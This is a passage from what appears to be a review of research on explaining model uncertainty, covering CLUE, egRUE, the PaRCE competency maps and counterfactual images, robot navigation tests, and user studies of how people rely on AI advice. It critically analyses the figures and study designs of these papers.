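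### What five medical experts did with the explanations

Wang and colleagues asked five medical experts about nine images of blood cells. Three of the classifier's predictions were right with low uncertainty, three wrong with high uncertainty, and three wrong with low uncertainty. The experts first saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed. They then saw which parts of the cell had caused the uncertainty, and said whether this raised, lowered or didn't change their confidence in the prediction.

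Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent over-reliance. The study is weak evidence for this, because half of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which gave the experts a reason to accept them. The study also had no group without scores, so the experts might have accepted more wrong predictions if they had not seen the scores.

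The explanations tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four of those 15 responses, confidence in the wrong answer rose because the highlighted areas matched what the experts found uncertain. Wang and colleagues present this as partly reassuring, but it also shows a risk that an explanation that seems sensible can make a wrong prediction more convincing.

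Five people are too few to establish how large any of these effects is. Even if all 30 responses were independent, a 12-in-30 result would be compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 58%. The real uncertainty is greater because the same five people looked at the same six images. The experts also reported only changes in confidence, so the study did not record whether anyone corrected a wrong diagnosis. Larger experiments have since measured decisions directly.

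### Choosing between the two methods

CLUE and egRUE detect different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a patient resembles hundreds in the training data, half of whom had cancer. The decoder would rebuild this familiar record easily, so egRUE could give a low score despite a 50% chance of error. Entropy would be high, and CLUE could look for a change that resolves the ambiguity. Now suppose the classifier confidently mislabels an unfamiliar image. Entropy would be low, so users would have no reason to run CLUE, but egRUE could still flag the image.

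Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that egRUE's explanations always refer to the actual patient, because it does not invent new inputs. This makes egRUE better suited to a clinician, who can recheck a measurement or ask a further question. CLUE is more useful to a developer, because a confident version of the input shows what kind of case the model handles well. egRUE does not produce one, so it could show that blood sugar accounts for most of the uncertainty, but not whether a higher or lower value would have removed it.

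There is no well-established way to check that either method identifies the right features. A feature can be important to a prediction and also be the reason for doubting it. Schiller and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally large house, whose size largely determines its predicted price but is also unlike anything in the model's training data. They tested eight combinations of methods that divide uncertainty among features, though not egRUE, on images of handwritten digits in which they had inverted the colours of random patches. The altered pixels should have ranked higher as causes of uncertainty than before the change. On average they ranked lower in all eight, and the researchers could not tell whether the explanations or the test was at fault.

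## Competency maps that show a robot which part of a scene is unfamiliar

CLUE and egRUE trace a model's uncertainty to features of the input. A robot that steers by camera benefits most from knowing which part of the image causes the uncertainty, because it can then drive around an unfamiliar object. The lunar vehicle that used only PaRCE's whole-image score could not do this and seldom reached its goal. A competency map scores each region of the image separately, so the robot can avoid the unfamiliar part of the scene and use the rest.

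### Five ways to make a map

Shortly before developing PaRCE, Pohland and Tomlin compared five ways to find the image regions that lower competency. All except cropping first segment the image with the Felzenszwalb algorithm, which groups similar neighbouring pixels and needs no training.

- **Cropping** cuts the image into a grid and scores each cell as if it were a whole image.
- **Masking** hides everything except one segment and scores the result.
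- **Perturbation** hides or alters one segment and checks whether the score for the image rises.
- **Gradients** calculates how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the score, then averages this over each segment.
- **Reconstruction** hides one segment, has an autoencoder fill it in and measures how far the result is from the original.

The tests used the same lunar, road-sign and park images as PaRCE. Each cell in the table gives the share of all pixels that the method labelled correctly as familiar or unfamiliar, the share of unfamiliar pixels it found, and the time per image.

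| Method | Lunar (unfamiliar objects) | Road signs (unseen class) | Park (unexplored area) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 71%, 70%, 1.54 s | 22%, 54%, 24.3 s | 38%, 48%, 0.26 s |
| Masking | 84%, 33%, 0.15 s | 48%, 20%, 5.17 s | 35%, 29%, 0.30 s |
| Perturbation | 84%, 30%, 0.12 s | 84%, 32%, 5.16 s | 38%, 22%, 0.33 s |
| Gradients | 82%, 51%, 0.07 s | 84%, 61%, 0.32 s | 77%, 81%, 0.13 s |
| Reconstruction | 96%, 89%, 0.08 s | 92%, 58%, 0.11 s | 76%, 79%, 0.05 s |

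Reconstruction was clearly the best at finding astronauts and structures on the moon. On the park images, it did about as well as gradients, and averaging the two maps found 90% of the unfamiliar pixels but produced more false alarms. Cropping, masking and perturbation were very slow on the road signs because they calculate a new score for every cell or segment.

The 92% accuracy for road signs is lower than a blank map would score. The unfamiliar part is the digit 2 on a 20 km/h sign, and the reported rates imply that it fills only about 3% to 4% of the pixels, so a map that marked nothing would be about 96% accurate. Only about a quarter of the pixels that reconstruction marked belonged to the digit. Pohland and Tomlin suggest that parts of the background may have looked less familiar than the 2, which resembles a 3. In the park, both of the better methods tended to miss gravel, which looks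 like the dirt and short grass in the training images.

Ordinary explanation maps, which highlight the pixels that led to a prediction, could not replace competency maps. Pohland and Tomlin tried ten of them on the lunar images, and none found more than 39% of the unfamiliar pixels. A classifier can label the ground "smooth" using only the pixels that show the ground, so an explanation map may not highlight an astronaut standing there.

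Reconstruction does not use the competency score, so the unfamiliar regions it shows may not be what lowered the score. The Gradients method measures the effect on the score directly, but it often missed dark structures that blended into the lunar background.

### The regional form of PaRCE

The regional version of PaRCE extends the reconstruction method to give each image segment a score between 0 and 1. It divides the image into segments, hides one, has a network fill in the gap and averages the error over the hidden pixels. It then converts this error into a score much as it does for a whole image, using errors on segments of held-out images to define what is normal. A network trained only on images of an uninhabited moon will probably fill an astronaut-shaped gap with ground or sky, so the error is large and the score is low.

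Pohland and Tomlin compared these maps with seven methods from anomaly detection, which is mostly used to find defects in products and abnormalities in medical scans. The table includes the two strongest of the seven, PaDiM and a student-teacher method. PaDiM learns what image features normally look like at each position. The student-teacher method trains one network to imitate another on familiar images, then looks for places where the imitation fails. Each cell gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar pixels, followed by the share of familiar pixels wrongly marked unfamiliar at a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

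| Method | Lunar | Road signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaRCE | 0.98, 7% | 0.89, 54% | 0.74, 94% |
| PaDiM | 0.98, 9% | 0.86, 44% | 0.84, 73% |
| Student-teacher | 0.95, 32% | 0.69, 72% | 0.92, 39% |

At that threshold, PaRCE's park map would mark almost the whole scene as unfamiliar. Pohland and Tomlin attribute this to the segmentation algorithm, which often divided the park images in odd ways. That is plausible but may not be the whole explanation, because PaDiM does not use these segments and its AUROC also fell sharply from the lunar to the park images. Running PaRCE again with better segments would show how much they matter.

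*Anomalies-by-Synthesis* (Jiang, Ancha and colleagues, 2025) gives some indirect support for the segmentation explanation, using a different system. An image generator trained on familiar off-road scenes redraws each camera image without its unfamiliar objects. It might replace a parked vehicle with dirt, so that comparing the two images shows where the vehicle was. Averaging the differences over segments from Segment Anything, a large general-purpose segmentation model, raised the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) from 0.40 to 0.57 on one dataset and from 0.65 to 0.71 on another.

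Jiang and colleagues' method took about 18 seconds per image, or 1.8 seconds with a faster and slightly less accurate generator. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the lunar vehicle would travel about 14 metres before the map was ready, or 1.4 metres with the faster generator. They tested the method only on stored images.

### How the planner uses the map

*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) uses the scores to help steer the simulated lunar vehicle. The planner samples 128 possible paths for the next six seconds and removes any that leave the camera's view. The baseline planner then picks the path that brings the vehicle closest to the goal and points it in the right direction.

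The planner with a map adds a check before making this choice. It projects each path onto the camera image, finds the lowest score among the regions the vehicle would cross, and discards the path if that score is below 0.8. For example, the direct path might cross four regions with scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.96. Their average is 0.82, but the lowest is 0.40, so the planner discards the path and may choose a longer one whose lowest score is 0.88. If every path fails the check, the vehicle backs up and turns away from the unfamiliar region.

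Pohland and Tomlin also tested a simpler response, in which the vehicle backs up and turns away as soon as a nearby region scores too low. They tried each response in two versions, one in which the planner uses the map alone and one in which it responds to the map only when the whole-image score is also low.

The threshold is meant to keep the probability of error below a limit chosen by the user, but the lowest score on a path does not measure that probability. If a path crosses three regions that each independently have a 90% chance of being familiar, the chance that all three are familiar is 73%, yet the planner keeps the path because its lowest score is 0.90.

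### Collisions and successes

The vehicle made ten trips in each of five situations. In two it went around an astronaut, in one it went up to the front of a habitat, in one it went around two sets of ladders, and in one it went between the two sets. For the four planners with maps, the study's summary figures don't match its results for the separate situations. The table gives the summary figures, with the averages of the separate results in brackets where they differ.

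| Scores used | Response | Reached goal in time | Hit something |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 70% |
| Whole image | turn away | 10% | 4% |
| Map | turn away | 90% (84%) | 10% (8%) |
| Map | choose another path | 88% (92%) | 8% (16%) |
| Both | turn away | 88% (76%) | 2% (10%) |
| Both | choose another path | 100% (92%) | 4% (14%) |

In both sets of figures, the map restored most of the successes lost with the whole-image score, and collisions stayed far below the baseline. The figures disagree on whether using the map is as safe as turning back. In the summary, the collision rate is 4% for both the whole-image planner and the best planner with a map. In the separate results, the rates are 4% and 14% respectively, so the extra successes may have come with more collisions.

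The results for individual situations show why it matters where the unfamiliar region is. To reach the habitat, the vehicle had to approach an unfamiliar building. The baseline planner always did this without a collision, but the planner with only the whole-image score failed all ten times, probably because the building kept the score low. The planners with maps succeeded in 90% to 100% of these trials. The combined planner that turned away never got through between the ladders, while the one that chose another path succeeded nine times out of ten.

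In the separate results, all seven of the best planner's collisions happened near the ladders. Pohland and Tomlin explain that the camera has a narrow view and the vehicle keeps no record of earlier views, so it can hit an obstacle that has left the picture. A map that kept the scores of nearby regions after they went out of view might prevent some of these collisions.

The baseline was weak because it chose paths using only distance and direction to the goal and had nothing to steer it away from obstacles. The study therefore shows that using a map is better than having no obstacle avoidance, but not that PaRCE's map is better than one from another method. PaDiM separated lunar pixels about equally well and took 0.05 seconds per image in this study, compared with 0.42 for PaRCE.

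### Doubt that has no location

Competency maps are based on the assumption that the cause of the doubt is in a particular part of the image. But poor lighting, sensor noise, and the glare and fog in the Tesla investigation can affect the whole image. Pohland and Tomlin tested only PaRCE's whole-image score on their altered images, and they acknowledge that their planner relies on the cause being local.

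The combined planner could respond badly to a dark scene. If darkness lowers the whole-image score but every region still scores above 0.8, the planner discards no paths and drives on. If every region scores below 0.8, it discards all paths and keeps backing up and turning, although turning does not brighten the scene. Slowing down or switching on a light would make more sense, but the map does not indicate either response.

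Like egRUE, a map of unfamiliar regions can also miss ambiguity, such as familiar ground that looks partly smooth and partly bumpy.

### Unfamiliar does not always mean dangerous

A robot trained on bare ground may be able to drive through tall grass even though the grass is unfamiliar. Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Do You Know the Way?*, warn that maps based on reconstruction error can wrongly mark new but passable ground as impassable. Their robot stops when an image looks unfamiliar and asks a person which of two points would be easier to drive over. Each answer takes about 1.5 seconds, and the robot retrains on it almost immediately.

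In simulated forests, warehouses and car parks, this robot reached its goal in an average of 94% of trials with the more cautious of two settings. A system that learned only from its own driving during the trip succeeded in 22%, or 90% when a person first drove the robot around for five minutes. The robot that asked for help took roughly twice as long to finish its journey as a version trained in advance on 4,858 labelled images, which succeeded every time. Asking for help is therefore most useful where nobody has been able to collect such images and someone is available to answer.

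Another solution is to keep the two judgements separate. In *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots*, Bricarello, Soares and colleagues (2026) built a map for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The map has separate layers for how the ground is likely to behave and how uncertain that prediction is. The robot predicts slipping, energy use and three other effects from camera images, then learns from what happens when its feet touch the ground. An operator can change how strongly uncertainty counts against a route without retraining the model. The robot can also become familiar with new ground by walking on it, whereas Pohland and Tomlin's vehicle only avoids unfamiliar ground.

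A robot can also learn directly from its failures. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) describes a planner that uses sensor data to predict where the robot will fail at its task. It had over 80% fewer navigation failures than earlier competence-aware planners that did not use this information. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) describes a detector that raises an alarm only when the robot performs worse than a limit established in familiar conditions. A harmless change in lighting should not trigger the alarm, but the alarm can sound only after the robot has performed badly. The paper includes tests on a real drone.

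A map of unfamiliar regions may miss familiar hazards. In simulations from *Language as Cost* (2025), a model that processes images and text marked the area around an occupied chair as hazardous because the person might suddenly stand up, and the area in front of a closed door because it might open. If the training images included chairs and doors, the map would probably mark neither area.

### Tests on physical robots

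Pohland and Tomlin's navigation tests were all simulated, but researchers have tried related ideas on real machines. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) trained an off-road vehicle's software on routes chosen by expert drivers. The software fills in parts of the terrain map that the sensors cannot see, and it predicts a range of values, rather than a single value, for how hard each patch of ground is to cross. Using both methods led to 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% faster driving, but the combined result does not show how much of the improvement came from accounting for uncertainty.

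Such a robot is more cautious when its planner gives more weight to uncertainty. In *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026), increasing this weight replaced short, risky routes with longer ones over more predictable ground. The tests included a real Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot. A simpler rule that treated all rough ground as impassable was too cautious, because the robot could walk over some of it.

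Unfamiliar obstacles also cause collisions outside simulations. In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026), a humanoid robot made ten trips through each of three obstacle courses. It never hit solid obstacles like those in its training, but it collided twice with ladders that had cardboard tubes sticking out and four times with thin tubes hanging at head height. When a safety filter limited how it could move near obstacles, it had no collisions. The researchers chose the hanging tubes because they are hard for lidar to detect, so the collision rate is a poor guide to ordinary rooms. Still, the result suggests that a robot can avoid some unfamiliar objects by detecting that something is in the way, without a map of what is familiar.

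A correct map does not keep a robot away from a hazard if the planner routes it through the marked area anyway. In *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (2026), a wheeled robot avoided a staircase in seven of ten trials. In the other three, the map had correctly marked the stairs as a hazard, but the planner aimed for a distant point beyond them and routed the robot through the marked area.

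## Altered images that show why a classifier's competency is low

A competency map can mark an astronaut in a scene, but it cannot show that the whole picture is too bright. In 2025, Pohland and Tomlin instead explained low competency by turning a low-competency image into a similar one with high competency, so that the difference would reveal the problem. If the new image is darker but otherwise the same, the original was probably overexposed.

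The new image is a counterfactual. CLUE used counterfactual images to explain low confidence on handwritten digits in 2020, before Pohland and Tomlin, who believed they were the first to do so. Their method alters the image to raise the PaRCE score, whereas CLUE alters it to reduce the classifier's own uncertainty.

### Five ways to alter an image

Each method starts with an image whose PaRCE score is below a threshold and tries to produce one that scores above it. None of them needs low-competency images for training.

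Image gradient descent changes the pixels directly. It repeatedly moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, until the score passes the threshold or the method reaches its step limit. As in CLUE, a distance penalty keeps the new image close to the original. The distance is LPIPS, which measures how different two images look and is 0 for identical images.

Feature gradient descent also changes pixels, but it measures the distance between the original and altered images by comparing the classifier's internal features for each. These features determine the softmax probabilities in PaRCE, so if they stay the same, the competency score can rise only because PaRCE's autoencoder copies the altered image better. However, the distance depends only on the direction of the two feature vectors, not their magnitude. Doubling every feature leaves the distance unchanged but can turn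 raw class scores of 2 and 1 into 4 and 2, which raises the higher softmax probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

Autoencoder reconstruction passes the image through PaRCE's autoencoder and uses the copy as the counterfactual, with no search. Because the autoencoder learned only from familiar images, its copy of an unfamiliar image tends to look more familiar than the original.

Latent gradient descent searches the autoencoder's latent space, as CLUE does. The search begins at the plain reconstruction and stops when the score is high enough.

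Latent nearest neighbours finds the held-out familiar image closest to the original in latent space and uses the autoencoder's reconstruction of that image. The reconstruction always comes from a real familiar image, but it may differ from the original in irrelevant ways, such as the position of a hill.

### Results on images with a known problem

Pohland and Tomlin introduced six causes of low competency into the lunar and road-sign images they had used for PaRCE, so that they would know the right explanation in advance. They used 100 images per cause in each set, or 1,200 in total. The "spatial" images contained the unfamiliar objects and 20 km/h signs from the PaRCE tests. For the other five causes, they altered the brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixelation of high-competency images, as before.

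The table shows how often each method produced a high-competency image and how long it took. For the road signs, it also gives the visible change (LPIPS) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images is from a set of real ones. A lower FID means the images are more realistic.

| Method | Success, lunar | Success, signs | Visible change, signs | FID, signs | Seconds per image, lunar and signs |
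|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0% | 0% | 0 | 29.8 | – |
| Image gradient descent | 80.0% | 98.3% | 0.01 | 83.6 | 1.19, 2.89 |
| Feature gradient descent | 81.3% | 95.8% | 0.02 | 80.1 | 3.16, 5.40 |
| Reconstruction | 88.7% | 74.7% | 0.49 | 8.7 | 0.005, 0.014 |
| Latent gradient descent | 98.3% | 100% | 0.47 | 8.5 | 1.05, 4.27 |
| Latent nearest neighbours | 99.5% | 91.3% | 0.53 | 9.2 | 0.007, 0.016 |

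Latent gradient descent was the most reliable method overall, but it was hundreds of times slower than reconstruction on the road signs. On the lunar images, the two methods had the same average visible change (0.59), probably because the reconstruction often scored high enough without adjustment. A system could save time by trying reconstruction first and using latent gradient descent only when the reconstruction's score is too low.

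In the published examples, the three methods that use the autoencoder's decoder often corrected the actual problem. They removed objects from the lunar scenes, darkened overexposed images, cleaned up noise and replaced the 2 on a 20 km/h sign with a digit from a familiar sign.

### Why changing pixels explains so little

The two pixel methods raised the score on nearly all the road signs with almost no visible change. A counterfactual should stay close to the original, but a person comparing the two images may see no difference, or only strange artefacts.

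A classifier adds up information from thousands of pixels, so tiny changes to many pixels can have a large combined effect. Suppose one class's lead over another is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights that average 0.02 in size. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction adds 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 to the lead. Two tied classes would go from 50% each to 88% and 12%, although hardly anyone would notice a 1% change in brightness.

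*Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that counterfactuals and adversarial examples, which are images attackers alter to fool a classifier, are solutions to the same mathematical problem, which is to find the smallest change that produces a different output. This is true whichever measure of distance is used. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, warn that standard gradient methods tend to produce adversarial examples, and they search in a compressed space instead.

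The road-sign results fit this account. Image gradient descent produced a visible change of only 0.01, yet the similarity between the classifier's features before and after was 0.54, where 1 means the same direction. Reconstruction changed the images far more visibly, but the feature similarity was about the same, at 0.59. The pixel methods also raised the FID from 29.8 to more than 80, so the new images were less realistic than the damaged ones by this measure.

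### A high score does not prove that the problem is fixed

Whether a counterfactual counts as a success depends on its PaRCE score, and three of the methods build their images with PaRCE's own autoencoder. An autoencoder usually reproduces its own output well because that output contains patterns it can already produce. PaRCE is therefore likely to rate such an image as familiar whether or not it shows the right thing. The FID has a related weakness because the real images it uses for comparison are the ones used to calibrate PaRCE.

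Suppose someone darkens a photograph of an 80 km/h sign, and the method turns it into a clear 60 km/h sign. The score would be high and the counterfactual would count as a success, although it suggests that the digit was the problem. Pohland and Tomlin had the undamaged image for five of the six causes, but their measures don't include comparing it with the counterfactual or checking whether the classifier gave the counterfactual the correct label.

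The six causes also leave out ordinary ambiguity. The autoencoder should copy an ambiguous but familiar scene accurately, so the reconstruction would look the same as the original and would not help explain why competency is low. Latent gradient descent might push the image towards one class, but the tests do not show how well this works.

### Can a language model name the cause?

Pohland and Tomlin next tested whether the counterfactuals helped a language model explain the low score in words. They used LLaMA 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, a publicly available model that accepts images. The prompt described the classifier's training images and the competency score, then asked for one sentence on which properties of the image might have reduced confidence. Some tests gave LLaMA only the original image, while others added a counterfactual beside it and a note that the classifier was more confident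 about the second image.

The table gives the percentage of explanations that named the right cause. The ranges cover the three methods that use the decoder.

| True cause | Lunar, original only | Lunar, with counterfactual | Signs, original only | Signs, with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8% | 21–28% | 2% | 0–1% |
| Brightness | 1% | 7–10% | 4% | 12–21% |
| Contrast | 6% | 8–13% | 0% | 1–3% |
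| Saturation | 1% | 7–14% | 0% | 11–14% |
| Noise | 6% | 73–82% | 10% | 64–74% |
| Pixelation | 91% | 77–87% | 98% | 81% |
| Average | 18.83% | 34.67–37.17% | 19.00% | 29.17–30.83% |

Most of the large improvement in average accuracy comes from images whose problem was noise. Without a counterfactual, LLaMA seems to have given pixelation as the cause for almost every image, including an overexposed sign and a noisy one in the published examples. Giving that answer every time would score 16.7%, close to the 19% it achieved. The counterfactual helped it distinguish noise from pixelation. It still misidentified the other four causes in the great majority of cases, although its accuracy on them rose from 4% to about 14% on the lunar images and from 1.5% to between 6% and 8.5% on the signs.

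Some wrong answers could mislead a user. LLaMA attributed the low score of one oversaturated image to a small blue object that was not in the image. For an image with too much contrast, it gave the opposite explanation, that the clearer image had more contrast.

The failure on the 20 km/h sign is surprising because the prompt listed all seven speed limits in the training data, and 20 was not among them. LLaMA only had to compare the number on the sign with the list. The counterfactual image showed a familiar number, but this did not help LLaMA.

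Zhu and colleagues would reject counterfactuals for such unfamiliar inputs. They argue that a counterfactual has to make sense within the classifier's possible classes, and give the example of an unfamiliar handwritten digit whose counterfactual is uninformative. Their objection is strongest when the counterfactual explains a prediction. When it explains why a prediction is in doubt, removing an astronaut from a lunar scene can still identify the problem, even though "astronaut" is not one of the classes. Changing a 20 into a 30 on a sign is less informative unless the viewer knows which signs the classifier has learned.

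Pohland and Tomlin marked the explanations themselves and do not describe an independent check. Generous marking could not plausibly explain the jump from 6% to over 70% on noise, but it could affect small differences, such as the rise from 1% to 7% on saturation. They also did not compare the counterfactuals with an ordinary clear image from the training data. The nearest-neighbour images changed more of the original than the other two kinds but helped LLaMA about as much, so an ordinary clear image might have been enough.

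### Fine-tuning made the counterfactual unnecessary

Pohland and Tomlin then trained LLaMA further on 3,000 new low-competency images for each dataset, 500 for each cause. Each image came with an automatically assigned explanation, such as "The original image is over-saturated." The training ran on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

The fine-tuned model identified the right cause for 98.17% of the lunar images and 99.83% of the road signs when given only the original image. Adding a counterfactual lowered accuracy to between 95.67% and 96.67% on the lunar images and made almost no difference on the road signs. The largest drop was for lunar images where brightness was the cause, from 90% to between 81% and 84%. Pohland and Tomlin suggest that the extra image may interfere with a model that has already learned to recognise the causes.

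Fine-tuning changed the task from answering an open question to choosing among six known answers. An ordinary image classifier with six classes might do this equally well, and a simple program could measure brightness, contrast and saturation directly. The fine-tuned model's accuracy is also weak evidence of how it would handle causes it was not trained on. It might attribute the low score of a photograph taken through a dirty lens to noise or contrast, because those are the explanations it has learned.

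Counterfactuals should be most useful when developers do not know the possible causes of low competency or have no labelled examples, but LLaMA's explanations were usually wrong under these conditions. For example, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the 20 km/h sign to at least 99%, but only after the model had seen 500 examples. A developer with that many photographs could instead train the original classifier to recognise the sign.

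### Stronger language models

Later models are much better at identifying image damage. In *SenseBench*, Zhong, An and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on satellite and aerial images with 22 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and cloud. The table shows the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the type of damage. The paired version includes a second image for comparison.

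| | One image | Two images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 11B | 42.2% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2% | 90.0% |
| People | 88.6% | 89.4% |

A second image helped the two stronger models considerably, which suggests they could make better use of counterfactuals than LLaMA did. The comparison is only approximate because the single and paired questions used different images, and the second image was a real photograph rather than an autoencoder's imperfect copy.

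The benefit was larger for cloud than for blur. Across all types of question, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 65% to 85% on images damaged by cloud, but only from 71% to 76% on blurred images. When comparing two images, it is easier to spot a cloud that covers part of the scene than a slight loss of sharpness.

Pohland and Tomlin added only one cause of low competency to each image, but a real photograph may be dark, noisy and compressed at once. Zhong and colleagues found that Gemini's accuracy on single images fell from 79.7% with one kind of damage to 41.2% with several, and GPT-5.4's from 64.2% to 41.5%. A good result on images with one added cause may therefore not hold for ordinary photographs.

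Fluent explanations can hide these mistakes. When Zhong and colleagues asked for written reports on pairs of images, 42% of GPT-5.4's reports received the lowest score for correctness, but only 2% received the lowest score for completeness. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain. Models trained to describe the quality of ordinary photographs also did poorly on the satellite images, averaging 46% accuracy at best, which suggests that fine-tuning a model on one kind of image may not help it with another.

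Without a second image, the task is hard even for people. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) asked 18 models to choose both the type and the severity of damage from four options. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 61.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 51.6%, compared with 65.7% for the majority vote of three people with imaging experience. Judging severity caused much of the difficulty. Individually, the people chose the right type 84% of the time but the right severity only 70%.

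GPT-5.4 got 38.4% of the mildest cases right and 72.9% of the most severe. Reasoning step by step before answering lowered accuracy in four of five comparisons between versions of the same model. Goyal and colleagues withheld the undamaged image because it would have reduced much of the task to spotting differences. A counterfactual is useful because it lets the viewer spot differences when no undamaged image exists.

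Neither benchmark tests whether a model can explain why a classifier's competency score is low. For example, a photograph can be slightly noisy but have a low score because it shows an unfamiliar sign. A model that correctly identifies the noise would still miss the reason for the score. Newer models may do better than those tested, but they would still need a way to check which problem affected the classifier, such as correcting only the suspected problem and seeing whether the score rises.

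### From explanation to correction

Pohland and Tomlin suggest that a system could use the explanation to correct an image before classifying it again, for example by darkening an overexposed photograph. This would be safer than classifying the counterfactual itself. The lowest speed limit the road-sign classifier can recognize is 30 km/h, so a counterfactual that turned a 20 km/h sign into one it recognizes could lead a car to accept a higher limit with high confidence.

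They did not test the explanations on people. They propose giving people the same task as LLaMA and measuring how often participants find the right cause with and without a counterfactual. People may recognise an overexposed or pixelated photograph without help. If so, the counterfactual would be more useful for subtle changes or for objects that look ordinary to a person but are new to the classifier.

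## Experiments on whether people decide better with uncertainty and explanations

Pohland and Tomlin did not test their explanations on people, but other researchers have measured what people do when they see an AI's uncertainty or an explanation of it. People in these experiments often valued explanations that did not reduce their mistakes. Lists of possible answers helped more in some trials, mainly when the lists were short or people had to choose from them.

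### What an experiment has to measure

The basic measure is how often a person using the AI is right, compared with the person alone and the AI alone. Someone who improves from 60% to 75% with an AI that is right 80% of the time has benefited from it, but is still less accurate than the AI alone.

An experiment should also count accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) separately from rejecting right advice. The table shows an invented example with yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one.

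| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 60% | 75% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 80% | 81% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 65% | 60% |

Display B makes people agree with the AI more often, which helps slightly if the AI is usually right and does harm if it is wrong half the time. Researchers often make half of the AI's answers wrong to have enough mistakes to study. People's accuracy in such an experiment is weak evidence of their accuracy with a better AI. The acceptance rates are more informative, although people may be less careful when mistakes are rare.

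Asking people how much they trust an AI does not show whether they decide better with it. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025), 196 people rated classifiers of handwritten digits for qualities such as trustworthiness and competence. Such ratings can show whether people prefer the better of two classifiers, but not whether they would notice a wrong prediction. The user studies of CLUE and egRUE did not measure final decisions either.

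### Explaining a verdict or explaining the doubt

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured people's decisions in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Qwen2.5, a 14-billion-parameter language model, had judged each claim true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants saw the verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents they could click to open. They had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

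One group also read an explanation of the verdict. A second read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which showed where the documents and the claim agreed or conflicted. The third read only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

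The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on whether people used the verdicts. The groups made good decisions 68% to 70% of the time, where a good decision means using a correct verdict or not using a wrong one. But the study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small one.

These figures measure people's evaluations of the AI's verdict, not whether they knew which claims were true. In an early version of the experiment, participants had to decide which claims were true, but they often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question.

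People used 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. However, the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was high equally often for right and wrong verdicts, which meant the certainty score could not help anyone tell which verdicts were right. The experiment shows that people respond to a certainty score, but not whether a good competency score would improve their decisions.

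The percentage was also easy to misread. The researchers had calculated it from entropy, so it was not an estimate of competency. For example, the model judged one claim about wind turbines false with 31% certainty. If that meant a 31% chance of being right, "true" would have been the better verdict.

### Why people valued the evidence

Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, the explanation in 51.8%, and the certainty percentage in 31.0%. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. The documents were in the same window, which probably made checking easier, and people may also have taken fact-checking more seriously than ordinary questions.

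The documents let people check the AI's output against its sources. Some participants became more sceptical when they noticed that a verdict or explanation contradicted a document. Explanations replaced some of this checking. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

The researchers left out the sources' names to avoid bias, and participants complained about this. Some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics, which is a poor test because misleading documents can contain them too.

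The study's results on trust are inconsistent. People who trusted the AI more reportedly used more of its verdicts, with a correlation of 0.43 across all participants, but the reported correlation within each of the three groups is negative. The overall and within-group correlations cannot all be right, because average trust and use of the verdicts differed little between the groups. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) is a thesis that reprints the study as a chapter, so it does not provide separate evidence.

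### Marking doubtful words

A language model's answer can contain several statements, some more reliable than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether it helps to show which parts are doubtful. The study gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

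One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw uncertainty at the relation level, in a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red, based on the probability the model had given to each word.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
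|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
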